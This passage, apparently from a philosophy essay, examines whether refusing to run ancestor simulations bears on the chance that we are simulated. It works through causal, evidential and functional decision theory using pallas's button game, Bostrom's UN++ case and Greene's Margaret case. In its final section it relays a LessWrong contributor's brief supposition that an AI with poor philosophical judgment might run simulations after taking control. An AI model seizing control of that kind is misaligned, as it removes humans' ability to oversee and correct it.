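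A further complication is that a laboratory might only appear to simulate people. As Thomas says, we could hear the computers running without having direct access to what went on inside them. Simulators might find it easy to give their simulated people laboratories whose simulations contain nobody, and Lewis's argument from counting worlds would not limit the number of such laboratories. Whether such appearances are more common in simulated worlds depends on what simulators want, and we know very little about that.

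### The simulations we would run ourselves

Crawford (2013), in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, argues that evidence that simulated people exist gives us no reason to think that we are simulated. Thomas takes from him the narrower point that finding many simulations would hardly make it likely that we live in one of *those*. Even if computers in our laboratory simulated quadrillions of conscious people, we would not be among them, because we are outside the computers.

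Schwarz makes a related complaint about some versions of the simulation argument in the blog post *Are we living in a computer simulation?* They start from the premise that our descendants will probably create many simulated people, and seem to infer that we are probably among them, even though we know that we are not in the future.

Canceling our own simulations therefore does not remove any place where we might have been, though it can still be evidence about simulators elsewhere.

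There is an exception for simulations that contain exact duplicates of us. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines a villain who is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message that he knows is true. Its senders have created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading the message, and will be tortured unless he, the duplicate, surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be 50% confident that he is the duplicate. His memories of being the original do not help him tell which one he is, since the duplicate has them too.

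Elga's principle covers only people who exist in the same possible world and whose situations feel the same from the inside, so it does not require us to take every imaginable deception as seriously as ordinary life. Most ancestor simulations would not meet the second condition, because the people in them would not share our experiences, such as looking at our laboratory.

But suppose a civilization is considering 99 simulations that reproduce its present deliberations exactly. If it decides to run them, 100 groups of people will have had these same thoughts and reached this same decision, and 99 of the groups will be simulated. On Elga's principle, its members should then be 99% confident that they are simulated. If they refuse, those duplicates will never exist, so the members can be sure that they are not among them. Schwarz would reject the inference to 99% confidence, because he denies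 that we must divide our credence equally among such situations. He thinks that hypotheses on which our experiences mislead us deserve very little credence from the start, even when people in that position exist in our own world.

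## What causal decision theory replies

The commenter who objected to the LessWrong afterlife proposal gave the causal reply. The commenter said that we cannot make an unsimulated world simulated, and pointed out that if our world is simulated, it is simulated already, and nothing we do can make that more likely.

This form of argument doesn't always work. A student who will either pass or fail can't conclude that studying is pointless, because studying affects which happens. The reply works here because anyone simulating us decided to do so before our simulated history began, so our decision comes too late to affect theirs.

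Even if the reply is right that we have no influence over whether we are simulated, our credence might still need to change. The proposal's author answered the reply with an example about a deck of cards. The chance that the bottom card is the queen of hearts starts at 1 in 52. After someone turns over 27 other cards without finding the queen of hearts, the chance rises to 1 in 25, although the bottom card has not changed.

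The commenter also doubted that our choice is evidence, since we know of only one intelligent species and since people's belief in a god is not evidence that the god exists. The author replied that gods do not depend on what people want, whereas ancestor simulations exist only if people choose to build them. The commenter answered that what matters is whether anyone has already built them, not whether anyone will. That is true, but a later choice can still be evidence about an earlier one. The strength of that evidence depends on the match rate, which causal decision theory does not determine.

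### A game with a thousand copies

The LessWrong post *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, by a user called pallas, turns the disagreement into a game. A player faces a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer creates 1,000 exact copies of her, each facing what looks like the same computer, but the copies' buttons create no further copies. No player knows whether she is the original, and each cares only about her own payoff.

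| | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Press "sim" | 1 | 0.2 |
| Press "not sim" | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Let p be the player's credence that she is the original. For a causal theorist, "sim" is worth 0.2 + 0.8p and "not sim" is worth 0.1 + 0.8p, so pressing "sim" gains 0.1 whatever p is.

An evidential theorist notes that identical players in identical situations all press the same button. If the player presses "not sim", the original did too, so there are no copies and she gets 0.9. If she presses "sim", there are 1,001 players and she is probably a copy. Her expected payoff is (1 + 1,000 × 0.2)/1,001, or about 0.20. Evidential theory therefore recommends "not sim".

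Several people in the thread thought the game was trivial, because "sim" pays more whether the player is the original or a copy. Others pointed out that the same reasoning leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In pallas's view, the choice "influences", in a broad sense, whether the player has been the original or a copy all along. In the post, pallas also asks what would happen if the computer made the copies a year later, and whether the player could then "choose" which year it is. A causal theorist would treat that question as a reason to reject the broad sense of "influences".

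One participant argued that the player should press "sim", because doing so lowers her expected payoff only by making her unsure who she is, and leaves the person who pressed it no worse off. The participant compared this to erasing the best evidence of global warming from everyone's mind, which would make people expect a catastrophe less without making it any less likely. The comparison illustrates the causal point that changing what one expects need not change what happens. On this view, a player who presses "not sim" learns that she is the original, but gives up 0.1 for that knowledge.

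The conflict also depends on the players being selfish. Another participant worked out the payoffs for players who all want the largest total payoff. Pressing "sim" then produces a total of 1 + 1,000 × 0.2 = 201, compared with 0.9 for "not sim", and both theories recommend "sim".

No one expects the correlation between civilizations to be perfect, as it is between identical copies. Suppose a civilization faces the same payoffs and a match rate of 90%. Running simulations gains it 0.1, and being at the ground level is worth 0.8 more than being simulated. Evidential theory therefore recommends refusing only if the civilization's credence that it is simulated would be at least 12.5 percentage points lower after refusing than after running simulations.

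In the earlier example where the odds of being simulated start at 500 to 1, the credence that we are simulated is 99.0% after refusing to run simulations and 99.9% after running them, so even an evidential theorist would run them. In the example with two equally likely worlds, only one of which contains simulations, the figures are 9% and 99.9%, so an evidential theorist would refuse. An evidential theorist therefore has to settle how common simulations are before deciding whether to run them, while a causal theorist does not.

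### Indicating and causing

A case without simulations shows how much evidence and influence can differ. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom imagines that in 2100 an all-powerful and very stable world government, UN++, learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts may damage human settlements. Each burst has a 90% chance of occurring. UN++ resolves that for each burst that occurs, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who will ever have lived.

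Suppose the odds of a single burst start at 9 to 1 in favor, and UN++ promises to multiply the number of humans who will ever live by 1,000 if the burst occurs. If it does, the people of 2100 will be among the earliest humans. On the Self-Sampling Assumption, with all humans who will ever live counted as observers, they are a thousand times less likely to find themselves so early if the burst occurs. The odds of a burst therefore fall to 9 to 1,000, a probability of less than 1%.

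Bostrom denies that UN++ can stop distant bursts by passing a resolution, even though it seems able to. Adopting the plan would indicate that the bursts will not happen, as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it. He also distinguishes the probability of an outcome given an act from the claim that the outcome would have followed if someone had acted. If UN++ never adopts the plan and a burst arrives, it is false that adopting the plan would have prevented it.

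The same distinction applies to ancestor simulations. A civilization that runs them and concludes that it is probably simulated should not regret the decision in the belief that refusing would have kept it from being simulated. If it is simulated, it would have been simulated even if it had refused.

According to Bostrom, UN++ should adopt the plan under non-causal decision theories if the bursts would be bad enough. Under causal decision theories, the plan is misguided, at least if a run of lucky escapes would not count as causation. Some theories of causation might count it if the run were long and remarkable enough. UN++ would then learn whether it had the power to prevent bursts only by seeing what it decided, so under causal decision theory it should do whatever it first guessed it would do.

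Bostrom finds some of these results strange enough to justify a more flexible theory, in which observers need not compare themselves with everyone who will ever live. Someone who rejects the UN++ inference can still accept that refusing to run simulations is evidence that we are not simulated, because that evidence relies on a resemblance between us and those who might be simulating us. In UN++, the government does not resemble the bursts, and the inference relies instead on its people's early place in history.

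### Margaret and the shutdown risk

So far, the player's choice has had no effect on her own survival. Greene describes a case in which it might. Margaret, a computer scientist, has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life, with varied starting conditions. Someone inside a simulation could not tell it from the ground level. To keep nested simulations from multiplying without limit, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program. The other simulated Margarets live out a natural lifespan.

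Margaret would love to see the results, but if she is already simulated, running the program will kill her. Greene assigns a value of 1 to running it if she is at the ground level and −1 if she is simulated. Not running it has a value of 0 either way.

Under evidential decision theory, Margaret should not run the program. Her simulated selves would have the same reasons as the ground-level Margaret, so deciding to run it is strong evidence that she is one of them, and the expected value of running it is negative.

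According to causal decision theory, running the program is worth (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q, where q is Margaret's credence that running it would end her. She should therefore run it if q is below 0.5 and refrain if q is above 0.5. But q depends on what she expects to do. She knows that the ground-level Margaret finished the program, whether or not she is that Margaret, but she doesn't know whether the ground-level Margaret ran it. If she expects to run it, she should think that the ground-level Margaret did too and that she herself is probably simulated, which is a reason to refrain. If she expects to refrain, she should think that she is at the ground level, where running it is safe, which is a reason to run it.

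Two participants in the discussion of pallas's game came close to this problem when they suggested reversing the copies' payoffs.

| | Run, at ground level | Refuse, at ground level | Run, if simulated | Refuse, if simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "sim" game | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The reversed game | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Margaret | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In the original game, running is better in both situations, so causal decision theory recommends running whatever the player's credence that she is simulated. In the reversed game and in Margaret's case, running is better at the ground level and worse in a simulation, so the advice changes whenever that credence crosses 50%.

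Greene compares Margaret's case with the Psychopath Button, which the philosopher Andy Egan devised as an objection to causal decision theory. Pressing the button kills all psychopaths. You would like that, unless you are one yourself. You are confident that you are not a psychopath, but also that only a psychopath would press the button. Under causal decision theory, it seems you should press it, since pressing cannot turn you into a psychopath. Egan thinks this is plainly wrong.

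Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, answers that under the theory, people should improve a first estimate before acting on it if they lose nothing by doing so. A blackjack player who may look at her face-down card should do so before asking for another. Similarly, someone who notices that she is inclined to press the button has learned something about what pressing it would do. She should revise her credences to account for this, and keep revising them until her inclinations give her no new information.

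Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, works out where this process ends. Suppose pressing the button is worth 10 if you are not a psychopath and −90 if you are, and doing nothing is worth 0. The process ends with you 10% inclined to press and 90% confident that you are not a psychopath. Pressing is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as doing nothing. The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that someone indifferent between two acts has no basis for being 90% confident of doing one of them. Schwarz replies that a person choosing between two equally good options can settle on one and then be confident of taking it.

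If there are millions of simulations and the decisions in them perfectly match Margaret's, the Self-Sampling Assumption makes her credence that she is simulated almost equal to her credence that she will run the program. Both credences settle at about 50%, where running the program and refraining are each worth 0. By Joyce's reasoning, she may then do either, though she will regret whichever she chooses. Greene finds it intuitively irrational to run the program. Joyce gives such intuitions little weight, because people make systematic errors about risk and tend to favor the status quo.

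The causal theorist's choice depends heavily on the payoffs. Greene made the reward for running the program unrealistically large, and the loss of a whole civilization would far outweigh the benefits of running simulations. Suppose that running simulations gains us 1 if we are at the ground level and loses us 99 if we are simulated, because our simulators would certainly shut us down. A causal theorist should then refuse whenever their credence that we are simulated is above 1%.

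With perfect matching, the instability would remain, since a civilization sure it would refuse would also be sure that running simulations was safe. But Greene notes that our simulators may have been less rational than we are, or less afraid of being shut down. Even if we refuse, there is then some chance that we are simulated. In the example with two equally likely worlds and a match rate of 90%, that chance is 9%. Running simulations is therefore worth 0.91 − 0.09 × 99, or about −8, even to a civilization that is sure it will refuse. If it expected to run them, it would think it more likely that it was simulated, and running them would be worth even less. Refusing is therefore the stable choice under causal theory in this case.

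Refusing to run ancestor simulations has no effect on whether we are simulated, but if we are, it may keep our simulation going. A causal theorist can therefore support the resolution as a precaution.

The size of the risk is much harder to judge than in Margaret's case. Greene's main evidence is that programmers today usually end a program that loops forever or exhausts its resources, and simulations within simulations might do either. He accepts that our simulators might respond differently, but thinks it irrational to run any experiment unless its chance of destroying us is exceedingly small. He points out that only extreme benefits would have justified even a 0.001% chance of disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

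The numbers above depend on how often simulators shut down civilizations that run simulations. If they shut down only one in ten, and the rest get the full benefit, running is worth about +0.1 to a civilization that expects to refuse, and the instability returns. A loss greater than 99 would restore the case for refusing.

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024), in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, dispute Greene's related warning that testing whether we are simulated could get us shut down. One of their reasons is that simulators might want to see what happens next. If Thomas is right that running simulations need not be evidence of being simulated, our credence that we are simulated may not depend on what we expect to do. The causal theorist would then face an ordinary gamble with a very large possible loss.

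### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Some decision theories are neither causal nor evidential. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that agents treat their decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Updateless decision theory, a related idea often discussed on LessWrong, recommends the policy that looks best before the agent considers her own evidence. An agent who follows this theory chooses for all her copies at once.

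Functional decision theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's forecast depends on the same function as the player's choice. It doesn't recommend avoiding a harmless act merely because a hidden condition causes both the act and a disease, since the disease doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. A high match rate between civilizations' decisions is therefore not enough to give a functional theorist a reason to refuse to run ancestor simulations. If we and our simulators would both refuse because we had worked through the same argument, the theorist can treat the two refusals as one decision. But if we would both refuse because we had inherited the same squeamishness, our refusal would be evidence about theirs without giving the theorist a reason to refuse.

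Applying these theories also requires specifying whose results count. A participant in the discussion of pallas's game tried to apply one of them and got stuck on the question "best outcome for whom?" The player should press "sim" if she wants the best result for the original or the largest total for everyone, but "not sim" if she wants the highest average payoff per player, since 0.9 is more than 0.20. Armstrong (2011), who developed a decision theory for agents unsure which of several people they are, likewise found that selfish and altruistic agents can reach different decisions.

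In a later LessWrong exchange, a contributor used this kind of reasoning to explain why most advanced civilizations might not run many simulations. The contributor set aside "lawful" simulations, in which the simulators never interfere, because the people inside have the same reasons for acting as people at the ground level. The contributor was worried about simulations in which the simulators might interfere, for example by switching off gravity one day. The argument concerns a civilization at the ground level that has survived its most dangerous technologies and can make a single collective decision. If it runs a billion simulations of the worrying kind, it can no longer be sure that it is not in one. So it refuses to run them and stays confident that it is not simulated, and every other civilization in its position reasons the same way.

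Another participant replied that a civilization might want the uncertainty. People could pass a law requiring future governments to run simulations with happy afterlives, so that they themselves would probably be in one. This participant thought the plan made sense on evidential theory but not on causal theory. They guessed that updateless theory would favor it for people who care more about themselves than about others, and that functional theory would not favor it even for those people. The first contributor called the plan a way of deliberately confusing oneself, and preferred paying a future government to re-create people openly, so that they would know where they were.

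Refusing to run ancestor simulations also faces a collective action problem. Each civilization that runs them adds to everyone's uncertainty, as a factory pollutes a shared lake, and some civilizations will not mind doing so. The first contributor conceded that civilizations near our own level might become able to run huge numbers of simulations before they were wise enough to refrain, and that an AI with poor philosophical judgment might run them after taking control.

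A civilization could also run ancestor simulations and still know that it was not in one of them, by simulating only the centuries before anyone could build such computers. Nobody inside those simulations would ever reach the point of deciding whether to run their own, as the civilization's members had. People living in the earlier centuries, as we do, could not rule out being simulated in this way.
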